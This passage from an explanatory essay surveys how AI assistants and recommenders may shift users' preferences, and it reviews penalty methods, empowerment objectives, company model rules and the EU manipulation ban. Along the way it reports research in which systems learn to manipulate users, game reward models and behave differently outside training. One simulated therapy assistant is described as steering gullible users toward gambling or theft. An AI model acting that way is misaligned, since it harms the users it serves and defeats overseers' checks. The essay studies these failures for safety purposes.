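Language, which is also part of people's surroundings, seems to be moving towards the models' style. *Communications of the ACM's Role Reversals* describes research at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development on 740,000 hours of recorded speech, including YouTube talks and podcasts, from before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, people more often used words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Levin Brinkmann, one of the researchers, thinks people unconsciously imitate what they hear around them, so the words could reach someone who never uses a chatbot.

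Recorded talks are imperfect evidence of how people speak, because a presenter may be reading a script that ChatGPT drafted. It is also unclear whether the change makes people easier for assistants to serve. A model may predict text more accurately when it resembles the model's own, but assistants already understand people who don't use words such as "delve". Hiromu Yakura, another of the researchers, is more concerned about a loss of variety. If people write more like the models, and new models learn from what people write, the language of both could become less varied.

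People can also change their behaviour on purpose because an AI might learn from it. The same article describes an experiment at Washington University in St. Louis with a bargaining game in which one player can reject an unfair split, leaving nobody with anything. Participants who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, at their own expense, and kept doing so later when no AI was involved. The lasting change reflected what people wanted the system to learn rather than what it already did well.

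### What it costs to leave

Once people have arranged their work around one assistant, moving to another takes time and effort, which economists call a *switching cost*. If a rival would save someone 10 minutes a day but moving takes 5 hours, they would recover that time after 30 days. Many people would still stay, because they would have to spend the 5 hours up front and could only guess at the saving.

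Stored memory makes it harder to switch assistants. An assistant that has notes on someone's job and family needs fewer explanations than a new one, though past conversations can also get in the way, as they did for Yang's executive. Saved prompts, connections to email and databases, and a team's shared habits also make switching harder. Configuration files are easy to move because they are ordinary text. Several competing agents read the same file, AGENTS.md, so a team that uses it can change agents without rewriting its instructions.

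Skills are harder to move. Quispe and Xu stress that they measured what people can produce with an agent, not what they know how to do. A Python specialist who releases a Rust program with an agent's help may be unable to repair it alone, and so may someone who once knew Rust but whose knowledge of it has faded. Both now depend on having an agent, but not on a particular one, since a rival product could do the repair.

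Tools for moving data therefore solve only part of the problem of switching assistants. ChatGPT lets users download their conversations. Anthropic gives people moving to Claude a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which then writes out what it has stored about them so they can copy it into Claude. European data protection law gives people a right to receive the data they have provided to a company in a form that other software can read, but regulators do not extend that right to conclusions the company has drawn from the data. Such tools reduce the time it takes to start again, which makes companies compete harder to keep their users. But the tools do not restore a lost skill or rebuild a team's connections, and they can carry an outdated picture of the user into the new product.

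### Telling a useful standard from a lost option

Twist and colleagues list several benefits of agreeing on a few tools: more people can read the code, somebody actively maintains the libraries, and programs work together. It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* notes that nearly 80% of new projects on GitHub used just six languages. This concentration could be a sign of health or of decline. A standard does harm when a tool better suited to some job becomes impractical because its libraries are out of date and the people who knew it have left.

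Griffiths claims that such patterns are difficult to reverse once they set in. Researchers could test this when a new model suddenly becomes good at a neglected programming language, by watching whether developers start to choose the language for the jobs it suits. If they do, the earlier narrowing was a sensible response to the tools of the time, and developers could still reverse it. If they still avoid the language, it has lost something else they need, and a survey of its libraries and maintainers might show what.

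Researchers would need the success rates of successive models on a fixed set of tasks in each programming language, with the tasks kept private so that the answers could not leak into training. They would also need to know which languages people choose for similar new projects with and without an agent. A large company could easily collect this second kind of data by giving agents to its teams in random order over several months. For assistants in general, it would help to know how many people leave after a data-transfer tool appears. If many did, that would suggest they had stayed to avoid losing the assistant's stored memory.

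Some of this data is becoming harder for outsiders to collect. *GitHub Language Trends*, an independent index of the programming languages used on GitHub, explains that GitHub's public activity record named each project's main language until September 2025. GitHub has omitted that information since October 2025, so anyone who wants it now has to obtain it separately.

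## Training penalties for shifting the user's preferences

Developers can change the training reward so that a system doesn't benefit from shifting users' preferences. One approach lowers the reward when those preferences depart from an approved path. Another calculates the reward as if the system had no effect on preferences, so changing them is neither penalized nor rewarded. Researchers have tested both approaches in simulations, and both require deciding how a person's preferences should have developed instead.

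### Predicting what a new recommender would do to people

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) contains the most developed penalty. In its setting, a recommender shows the user a *slate* (a list of items), the user picks one, and their preferences may then shift. One list of numbers, uₜ, describes the user's preferences at step t, and another, xₜ, describes the item they pick. Engagement is xₜ·uₜ, the same multiply-and-add score that Dean and Morgenstern used for how much a reader likes an article.

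Platforms record slates and choices but never see uₜ. The method works around this in four steps.

1. **Learn how preferences change.** A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and estimates what the user will prefer next. An assumed formula turns that estimate into a prediction of what they will pick from the next slate. Training corrects the network whenever the real choice differs.
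2. **Simulate the new policy.** The new recommender picks a slate, the network predicts a choice, and both go into the user's history. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible futures for the user.
3. **Simulate a safer alternative.** The network works backwards from a user's recorded choices to their likely initial preferences, then forwards again under a different recommender.
4. **Put the comparison into the training objective.** The developer then trains the new recommender on simulated users, with a penalty for departing from the safer course.

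Under the formula assumed in the first step, users are more likely to choose an item the more often it appears in the slate and the more they like it. The probability of choosing x is proportional to (x's share of the slate) × e^(β x·u), where x·u measures how much the user likes x, and a higher β means users choose more consistently. Without some assumption of this kind, nobody could tell a change in users' preferences from a change in how they act on them.

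### From distances to a formula

Carroll and colleagues name courses of preference change that they somewhat trust, called *safe shifts*, and treat large departures from them as suspect, so they don't have to define a bad change. In one safe shift, the user keeps their initial preferences u₀. The other is the natural preference shift, which here means the preferences nₜ that the user would develop under a recommender that picks at random.

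The distance between the new policy's effect and a safe course v is

D = E[Σ (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ)]

This distance compares how much users like their chosen items with how much they would have liked the same items if their preferences had followed the safe course. In the earlier example from Dean and Morgenstern's model, three politics articles raised a reader's liking for politics from 0.60 to 0.93. A fourth would score 0.93 under the reader's current preferences and 0.60 under the initial ones, so it adds 0.33 to the distance from the initial preferences.

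Training maximises engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from the initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from the natural ones. Collecting terms gives, for each step,

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·nₜ

If the two weights add up to less than 1, dividing everything by the first bracket does not change which policy is best. This leaves the objective in its final form:

E[Σ (xₜ·uₜ + w₁ xₜ·u₀ + w₂ xₜ·nₜ)]

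The two added terms are engagement evaluated using the user's initial preferences and engagement evaluated using their natural preferences. The experiments weighted all three terms equally (w₁ = w₂ = 1), which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = ⅓.

Written this way, the penalty acts as a bonus for items the person would have liked anyway, rather than a measure of how much their preferences have changed. If the reader's liking for politics had fallen from 0.60 to 0.40, another politics article would add −0.20 to the "distance" and so improve the score. A change in taste adds no penalty if it never affects how much users like the items they choose.

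### The simulated test

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and most start near 130°. Users gradually adopt tastes that they expect their feed to satisfy. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° choose more consistently, and a recommender gets more engagement from consistent users. This effect is stronger at 270° (β = 4) than at 80° (β = 1), which gives a recommender an incentive to move users toward 270°. An item at 270° is a poor match for a user who starts at 130°, because the cosine of the 140° angle between them is about −0.77.

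The data consisted of 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training the network and 2,500 for checking it. In the first tests, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, with complete information about how the users' preferences worked. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Training | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
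|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users away from their initial tastes and concentrated them in one region of the circle. It had the highest engagement, but judging by their initial tastes, users would on balance have slightly disliked what it led them to choose. The recommender trained only for the next step had a similar but weaker effect. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users closer to both safe courses.

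Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but few companies would agree. Compared with 5.71, the drop is about 8%, and this comparison is more relevant to the many platforms that still train for the next click.

The penalised recommender was trained to increase the sum, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows only that the training worked. Whether these users were better off depends on whether the sum is a good measure of their welfare, which cannot be determined from the simulation. The bottom row also gives cause for concern, because the chosen items suited the users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28).

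### When the model of the user is wrong

A real developer would have to rely on the learned network for both training and evaluation, but the network's estimates were too high for the policy it was meant to flag. Its estimate for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender was 8.91 on the summed measure, when the true figure was 6.33. When that recommender trained inside the learned model instead of on the simulated users themselves, the estimate was 7.17 and the true figure was 3.36.

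Most of the second error came from the natural-preference term, which the network estimated at 1.48 when it was actually −1.83. Its estimate of engagement was nearly right (6.49 against 6.40), so a developer who checked only engagement would have missed the problem. An unpenalised policy probably moves users further from the network's training data, which would make the network's errors largest where the harm is greatest.

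The network still correctly rated the penalised recommender far higher, though, and its estimate for that recommender was close (15.15 against a true 15.52). Its estimates are therefore good enough to choose between two candidates, but not to decide whether a single candidate is safe to release.

The choice formula is another weak point. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a somewhat wrong value of β, its estimates of preferences stayed fairly accurate, but larger errors made them worse. A wrong formula also made the network worse at predicting choices, so a platform could detect the problem by comparing predictions with users' actual choices. Carroll and colleagues also note that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways than simulated ones, and that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be advantageous.

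### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar and colleagues take the other approach. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately trying to change it could easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. To penalise the wrong beliefs, a recommender's designer would have to say which ones are right, and few people would want that.

Their method, the *path-specific objective*, builds on diagrams that trace how an action leads to a reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, showed how to read from such a diagram which parts of the world a system could have a reason to control. If an arrow runs from the action to the user's preferences and another from there to the reward, the system may gain by changing the preferences. The path-specific objective cuts the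 first arrow when it calculates the reward. It scores an action a by

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

where U is the total reward, ā is a default action, and Z(ā) is how the delicate part of the world would have developed after that default. The action still has its real effects on the user. The system just gets no credit for them.

In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. The path-specific version calculates rewards as if the person were still blocking the short path, so it takes the long one. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short path. This method removes the agent's incentive to push the person in but gives it no reason to rescue them.

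When Farquhar and colleagues applied this to Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, they tried three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed. The first held users' original interests fixed, the second assumed a simple rule for how interests usually evolve, and the third simulated a recommender that chose at random. All three reduced drift by similar amounts, though the third reduced it slightly more. Each added less than 15% to training time. None noticeably changed how users' loyalty to the site developed, which the researchers intended because they considered it fair to win loyalty through good service.

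### Penalising change or ignoring it

The rearranged formula shows that the 2022 penalty and the path-specific objective, though they look like opposites, both score items by preferences that the system cannot change. The path-specific objective replaces ordinary engagement with this score, while the penalty adds the score to ordinary engagement, so some reward for influence remains and the other terms have to outweigh it.

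The penalty and a path-specific objective differ more in how they treat a user whose preferences are changing. Under the penalty, the simulated user still makes the choices, and one term rewards the system when a choice suits the user's initial preferences. An easy way to get such choices is to keep those preferences from changing, so the system can gain by discouraging changes of mind that it had no part in. Krueger and colleagues preferred hiding an incentive to opposing it because of this danger. Carroll and colleagues recognise that a system trained on this term alone would try to keep preferences static, and they include the natural-preference term partly to hedge against that. A path-specific objective avoids the problem because neither changing the user's preferences nor preserving them affects the calculated reward.

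Removing the incentive to change users' preferences does not protect against side effects. Farquhar and colleagues say it makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but withstands any amount of fumbling. People's preferences may not be this stable. If the articles that most interest someone also happen to radicalise them, a recommender that selects articles only for interest will radicalise them even without an incentive to do so. A penalty on preference change could at least take that shift into account.

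Experiments also can't measure a path-specific effect beyond a single step without further assumptions, because nobody can observe a world in which the system acted but the user's preferences developed as though it hadn't. A simulator can calculate the effect, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) later used the idea against deception, along with a second method called shielding, but tested them only in two simple games.

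### Four objectives and the cases that defeat them

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask which objective a developer should choose if the measurement problems were solved and the developer knew every preference a person might come to have. The four objectives below are attempts to improve on simpler ones that use only the person's judgement at the start, at the end or at each moment. Rₜ(θ) is the score that a person in state of mind θ would give to step t, and pₜ(θ) is the probability that they would be in that state if the system did nothing.

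| Objective | What training looks for | A case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | The highest E[Σₜ Σ_θ pₜ(θ) Rₜ(θ)] | Derek, who would hate being a poet |
| Constrained | The highest E[Σₜ Rₜ(θₜ)] among policies that leave the development of θ exactly as it would have been | A tutor or trainer, whose job is to change people |
| Privileged | The highest E[Σₜ Rₜ(θ*)] for one chosen state θ* | Bob, if the developer picks the believer; Derek, if the developer picks the ambitious man |
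| Unambiguous desirability | A policy that every θ rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Diana on her couch |

**Natural shift** is the closest of the four to the 2022 penalty and the path-specific objective, which may share its failures. Derek, the would-be poet in Parfit's example, keeps his ambition if left alone, so the objective always judges by that ambition and fails him just as initial reward does. It also fails with clickbait. A reader who sees only ordinary news stays trusting, and a trusting reader likes a clickbait headline more than a plain one. The objective therefore keeps serving clickbait to a reader who has become disillusioned. Judging by preferences that the system cannot change removes the reward for changing the user's actual preferences, but the system may still change them while pursuing something else.

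The **constrained** objective closes this gap by forbidding any influence on how the person develops. That rules out making Derek a poet, but also teaching, therapy and most of what people want from a personal trainer. In all five examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, the best policy it allows is to do nothing.

A **privileged** objective works well if the developer picks the right θ*. One candidate is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which Eliezer Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition. Nobody has ever been in that state of mind, so nobody can provide ratings from it. Even a well-chosen θ* can lead the system to shift the person's preferences away from θ*, as happens with Derek's ambition.

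**Unambiguous desirability** gives every version of the person a veto. A policy π qualifies only if

E[Σₜ Rₜ(θ)] under π ≥ E[Σₜ Rₜ(θ)] under doing nothing, for every θ

Under this objective, a qualifying policy is acceptable if no change could make it better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This avoids adding up the scores of different selves, which is what led to Bob's conversion.

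### Why the cautious objectives end in doing nothing

In Bob's case, each conspiracy theory the system shows him lowers the original Bob's total by 110 points compared with doing nothing. No horizon is long enough to make up the loss, because Bob's enjoyment after he becomes a believer doesn't count towards that total. The veto therefore rules out every policy that ever shows him a conspiracy theory, which leaves only inaction.

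This is a good result for Bob. But Diana's numbers are the same, so Diana when tired can veto every nudge to exercise, including those she will be grateful for an hour later. Each additional state of mind the developer considers adds another possible veto, while doing nothing always passes because it is the baseline for the test. The constrained objective is similarly biased toward inaction, since a policy that changes nothing meets a ban on change. Better data about people would not remove this caution, because it is built into the comparison.

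Sometimes every version of the user agrees. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Each Taylor who might result prefers their own career, but both, like the present Taylor, think that staying stuck is worst. The objective then permits the assistant to encourage either career, but gives no basis for choosing between them.

Unanimous approval isn't always reassuring, though. In another of their examples, which they admit is rather implausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. Unambiguous desirability selects this policy, yet the man's score for his days falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target. Each version of him approves of the extra water,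 but none gets to compare being anxious with being calm.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing an assistant can do would be welcome to every version of a person, its makers might reconsider building it. I would take that seriously for a feed that can change people's politics. It seems too strong for a fitness app, where the objection would come from the user in a mood they downloaded the app to overcome.

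A softer rule would allow some influence but penalize it, as the weights in the 2022 penalty do. Someone then has to decide how much influence a gain in engagement justifies. The equal weights in the simulation were a hedge between three imperfect measures, and the paper does not argue that a unit of engagement is worth the same under all three.

### What to compare the user with

All these methods need a picture of the user without the system's influence, and each available picture has something wrong with it.

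Initial preferences are the simplest to use. But "initial" usually means when the records begin, and earlier algorithms may already have shaped the user by then. Carroll and colleagues point out that predicting forwards from a user's present state would miss such effects, so their method also tries to reconstruct preferences from the start of the user's time on the platform. It cannot go back further, so someone who arrived with tastes shaped by another site's feed would count as uninfluenced.

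Natural preferences allow for personal growth, in principle. Carroll and colleagues would ideally define them as what a person would come to want if they could access and take in all content. Since nobody can do that, the researchers substitute a random feed, which at least isn't designed to steer people. A random feed can still shift preferences, as it did in the news simulation. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, whereas real people shown random videos would probably close the app.

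The natural course may not be a good one either. In the simulation, users with random feeds drifted towards 80° while the unpenalised recommender took them to 270°, and neither position on the circle is inherently better. Some people left to themselves become lonelier or more extreme. Training a system to stay close to that course discourages it from helping them do better, because the penalty applies to helpful departures as much as harmful ones. Carroll and colleagues accept this, since they never meant their list of safe shifts to be complete. A developer could add others, such as the changes people report after successful therapy, but would then be deciding which changes are good, a judgement the method was designed to avoid.

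### What researchers have tried by 2026

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language model, or a recommender serving real people, with a penalty on measured changes in users' preferences. Related work since 2022 is mostly theoretical. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses what happens when an algorithm assumes that tastes are fixed while its recommendations are changing them. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender that never suggests harmful content but whose users can find it elsewhere. In this model, the best recommendations are drastically different when tastes can change than when they are fixed, so a developer's decision to ignore influence affects what users are shown.

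Models of how preferences change can also be used to shift them deliberately. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) works out how a recommender should choose items to shape what a population likes. A platform that had built the network from the 2022 method would already have most of what it needs to do this, and would only have to change the objective.

Existing penalties for language models apply to what the model writes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) penalises habits that a reward model overrates, such as stacking several questions in one reply or framing a question as a set of options. In conversations with simulated users, training without the penalties first improved results on a separate benchmark, MindEval, then worsened them while the reward model's scores kept rising. With the penalties, the MindEval results stayed high. This helps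 against feedback gaming, but it would not stop a model from changing what people want through replies that contain none of the penalised habits.

The 2022 method would be hard to apply to chat assistants, even apart from its cost. A chatbot's user does not choose from a slate, so no simple formula links what they type to what they prefer. It is also unclear what would replace the random recommender, since an assistant that replied at random or not at all would be useless. The method also trains against simulated people, which is risky because an assistant trained with a role-playing user can earn higher rewards without real people liking it any better.

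Recommenders are a more realistic place to start, because platforms already log what they show users and what users choose. A platform could test the first half of the method without exposing anyone to a new algorithm, by training the network only on data from before a past change to its feed and checking whether it predicts how people's choices shifted afterwards. If it doesn't, its predictions would be of little use as a penalty.

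## Written rules of conduct and rewards for the user's own abilities

A developer can also try to limit an assistant's influence without predicting what its users would otherwise have come to want. One way is to write rules for the assistant's behavior and train it to follow them. Another is to reward it for increasing what people are able to do, whatever their goals are.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

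In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from training Claude on a simple list of rules. Anthropic tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should suspect that something has gone wrong.

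Anthropic also tells Claude not to optimise for engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people go back to because the friendship does them good. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, has been reorganised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

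Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to influence. A model that aims only for immediate approval serves people badly, but one that privately decides what they "really" want replaces their judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

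In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises not to let its models be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 update left this part unchanged. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to judge which time on the site benefits the user.

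Anthropic's test for reliance shares a weakness with final reward. Bob the believer would, on reflection, endorse his supply of conspiracy theories, because the system has already changed him. OpenAI's approach is a little safer here because the model flags a concern before the user acts, but it works only if the model detects the problem.

### How a written rule enters training

In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that this text was not in the instructions the model receives at the start of a conversation. He also reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used it in training. The published constitution is the official version of that text.

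Anthropic uses the constitution partly to produce training material. Claude writes conversations where the constitution is relevant, drafts answers that fit it, and ranks answers by how well they comply. Training on this material makes compliant answers more likely, even when the constitution is not in the prompt.

One of OpenAI's methods, called deliberative alignment, takes a similar route:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant rules, reasons about how they apply, and answers.
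2. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers train the assistant on the requests, reasoning and answers with the rules removed, so that it learns to recall them.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards further answers that the grader approves.

The grader is a weak point in both cases because it can reward only the compliance it can detect. When Williams and colleagues filtered training conversations for harm, the filter caught false claims of success but often missed an assistant talking users out of their bookings. Rules can also compete with other rewards. OpenAI admits that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites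 its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company's models "do not yet fully reflect" the October version.

The Spec also covers only the model. OpenAI says the Spec does not describe the whole product, which includes features such as memory. A company could therefore train a model to respect users' autonomy and still choose between finished versions based on how often users return.

Most published tests of compliance are short. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, which tests as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of example scenarios. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, although part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release.

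*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), an independent test, used simulated requests to measure whether assistants encourage learning, leave important decisions to the user and avoid manipulating the user's values, among other things. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but did worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. A single agency score can therefore make it hard to see the failure that matters most for drift.

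No published test appears to track the same users across many conversations to check whether an assistant follows these rules. This gap is serious because an assistant could pass every test of single replies while nudging thousands of people slightly in the same direction.

### A programmer asks which framework to use

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant which web framework (a ready-made structure for building applications) to use for a new project with 100 coding tasks. The assistant would fail at 5 of the tasks in a popular framework and at 30 in a rarer one, and each failure would take up half an hour of the programmer's time. The rarer framework suits the project better and would save 8 hours of other work.

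| | Popular framework | Rarer framework |
|---|---|---|
| Hours lost to failures now | 2.5 | 15 |
| Hours saved by the better fit | 0 | 8 |
| Net cost now | 2.5 | 7 |
| Net cost if the next model fails at only 8 tasks in the rarer framework | 2.5 | −4 |

Today the popular framework is the better choice by 4.5 hours. After the next model arrives, the rarer framework would have been better by 6.5 hours. The popular framework is therefore a good recommendation for a project that will be finished next month, but may be a poor one for a project that will run for years. In both cases, the recommendation steers the programmer towards work the assistant does well.

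Neither company's rules forbid the recommendation, and they shouldn't. Under Anthropic's disclosure test, Claude could comfortably say that it suggests the popular framework partly because Claude makes fewer mistakes with it. Under OpenAI's guidance, the model should mention a consequence the programmer may have overlooked, such as still being tied to that framework after the assistant gets better at others. An honest assistant would give its reason, say how long that reason is likely to hold, and let the programmer decide.

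A model may not know why it favours a framework. In tests by Twist and colleagues, models often named one programming language as the best for a project and then used another. A rule about disclosing influence can catch a motive the model is aware of, but not a habit it picked up from training data. The developer could help by measuring the failure rates and giving them to the model.

Under OpenAI's new guidance on context, as Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. This is a sensible guard against the lock-in that Yang studied. But under the guidance, the model should also use this information silently or naturally where it can, so a programmer might not realise that a recommendation is based on a stored record of what they used last year.

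Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The framework question is difficult because individually defensible replies can have an indefensible combined effect. If a million programmers get the same reasonable advice, the rarer framework may lose the users who would have maintained it. Anthropic asks Claude to remember that it talks to so many people that its nudges can affect society more than one person's would, but a model that handles one conversation at a time has little information to help it follow that instruction.

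### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

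Lack of intent is not a complete defence, because the wording "aim or effect" covers unplanned distortion and the Act's preamble states that a company need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they win approval during training on human feedback. The preamble also mentions harms that build up over time, so a company cannot rely entirely on the harm having been gradual.

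Most drift would still fall outside the ban. The framework advice involves no manipulative technique or significant harm, and a gradual preference for tasks that an assistant does well would usually involve neither. The ban is more likely to cover the simulated therapy assistant, because it learned to single out gullible users and encourage them to gamble or steal. But a regulator would still have to show that the assistant caused the user's decision, which is hard when the user already wanted to act that way.

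### Rewarding what people can do

Rules tell an assistant what to avoid, whereas an *empowerment* objective gives it something to increase. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Its standard definition is

max I(A; S′)

Here A is the person's action, S′ is the state that follows, and I is the *mutual information* between them, or how much can be learned about one from the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, so the measure reflects what the person could do, not what they usually do. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results.

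Suppose a user can ask an assistant to draft an email, fill in a tax form, check a contract or book a flight. If all four requests work, there are four possible results, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If contract checks and bookings both fail, those two requests produce nothing, so there are only three possible results, and the figure falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Unreliability also lowers the figure. The choice of whether to request a single task gives 1 bit if the assistant always completes it, but only 0.32 bits if it succeeds half the time.

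Talking the user out of flying would leave the score at 1.58 bits, while repairing the booking tool would raise it. The formula doesn't include the user's preferences, so the assistant gains nothing by changing them. Empowerment resembles the path-specific objective in this respect, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate how those preferences would have developed. It also has the same gap. An assistant that happened to put someone off travelling for life would lose no points, because the person could still book a flight.

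Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models on an approximation of this idea in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their method, Empower, starts with code people have already written. Code that a language model can easily predict involves little choice, so an assistant can write it without taking a decision away from the programmer. Empower therefore trains the assistant to complete the predictable stretch and then stop.

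Suppose the next four fragments of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the assistant may continue while their product stays above 0.5. The product is 0.73 after three fragments and 0.15 after four, so the assistant writes three and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often. Simulated programmers working on hard problems succeeded nearly three times as often with it as with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation.

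These results show that an assistant that stops at decisions can be useful and popular. The study did not test what the programmers could do afterwards, so the results don't show whether they became more capable. The method may also favour popular frameworks, because their code is presumably easier for a language model to predict. The assistant would then write longer stretches of it, making those frameworks more convenient to use.

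A developer also has to decide whether to measure empowerment with the assistant present or absent. A Python specialist who can release a Rust program with an agent's help has more power while the agent is available, but perhaps less without it if old skills fade. Rewarding only the power users have with the assistant would favour dependence, while rewarding only the power they have without it would push every assistant to teach, even when a user just wants a tax form filled in.

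### When one person's power is another's loss

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests what happens when an assistant empowers one person while others are nearby. In simple grid worlds with two simulated people, an assistant trained to empower one of them could sharply reduce the other's influence and reward. Training it to empower both lessened the problem, but its user then received less reward.

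Rewarding an assistant for the sum of everyone's empowerment may not be enough to make it share resources. For example, two colleagues might share a test server with four time slots a day, of which each uses one. If an assistant reserves all four for its user, the user has four options (2 bits) and the colleague has no choice (0 bits). If each gets two slots, each has 1 bit. The total is 2 bits either way, so the sum gives the assistant no reason to share. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that penalises inequality, which would favour the even split, though how heavily to penalise it is a political question.

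### Preferences built through interaction

Kanwal and Tran include empowerment as a fallback in their proposal. They call the proposal *constructive alignment* because they hold that people construct preferences by acting, using tools and answering questions, rather than simply revealing ones they already had. They cite experiments in which people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. On this view, even asking users what they want affects their answer, so there is no uninfluenced preference for an assistant to find.

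They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Besides limiting regret and conflict between these layers, they require that an assistant not increase factual errors in the beliefs that preferences depend on. When the assistant is unsure what someone wants, it should put more weight on keeping their options open. In the programmer's case, these rules would stop the assistant from falsely saying that the rarer framework is obsolete, and would favour code that is easy to move later.

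A further condition, called bounded influence, limits how far and how fast the system may shift someone. At each step t, it compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀)

Here d is some measure of distance. No single Δ(t) may exceed a set maximum, and their sum may not exceed a budget B.

Because the sum counts every step, lasting changes use more of the budget than brief ones. A shift of 0.1 that begins on the first day of a month and persists for 30 days uses 3 units, while the same shift on the last day uses 0.1. This is appropriate for a limit on drift, but it also means that a tutor uses more of the budget by teaching something early. Another problem is that Δ compares averages. If a feed is equally likely to push someone 0.5 to the left or 0.5 to the right, their expected position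 does not move, so Δ is zero.

Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and have not tested it. They leave open the distance measure, the limits and the baseline, and say that these choices involve value judgements. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor, which would avoid the bias towards doing nothing. The programmer's baseline could be a knowledgeable colleague, an assistant equally good at every framework, or no advice. The same recommendation could count as a large influence under one of these baselines and no influence under another.

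## How the drift can be detected

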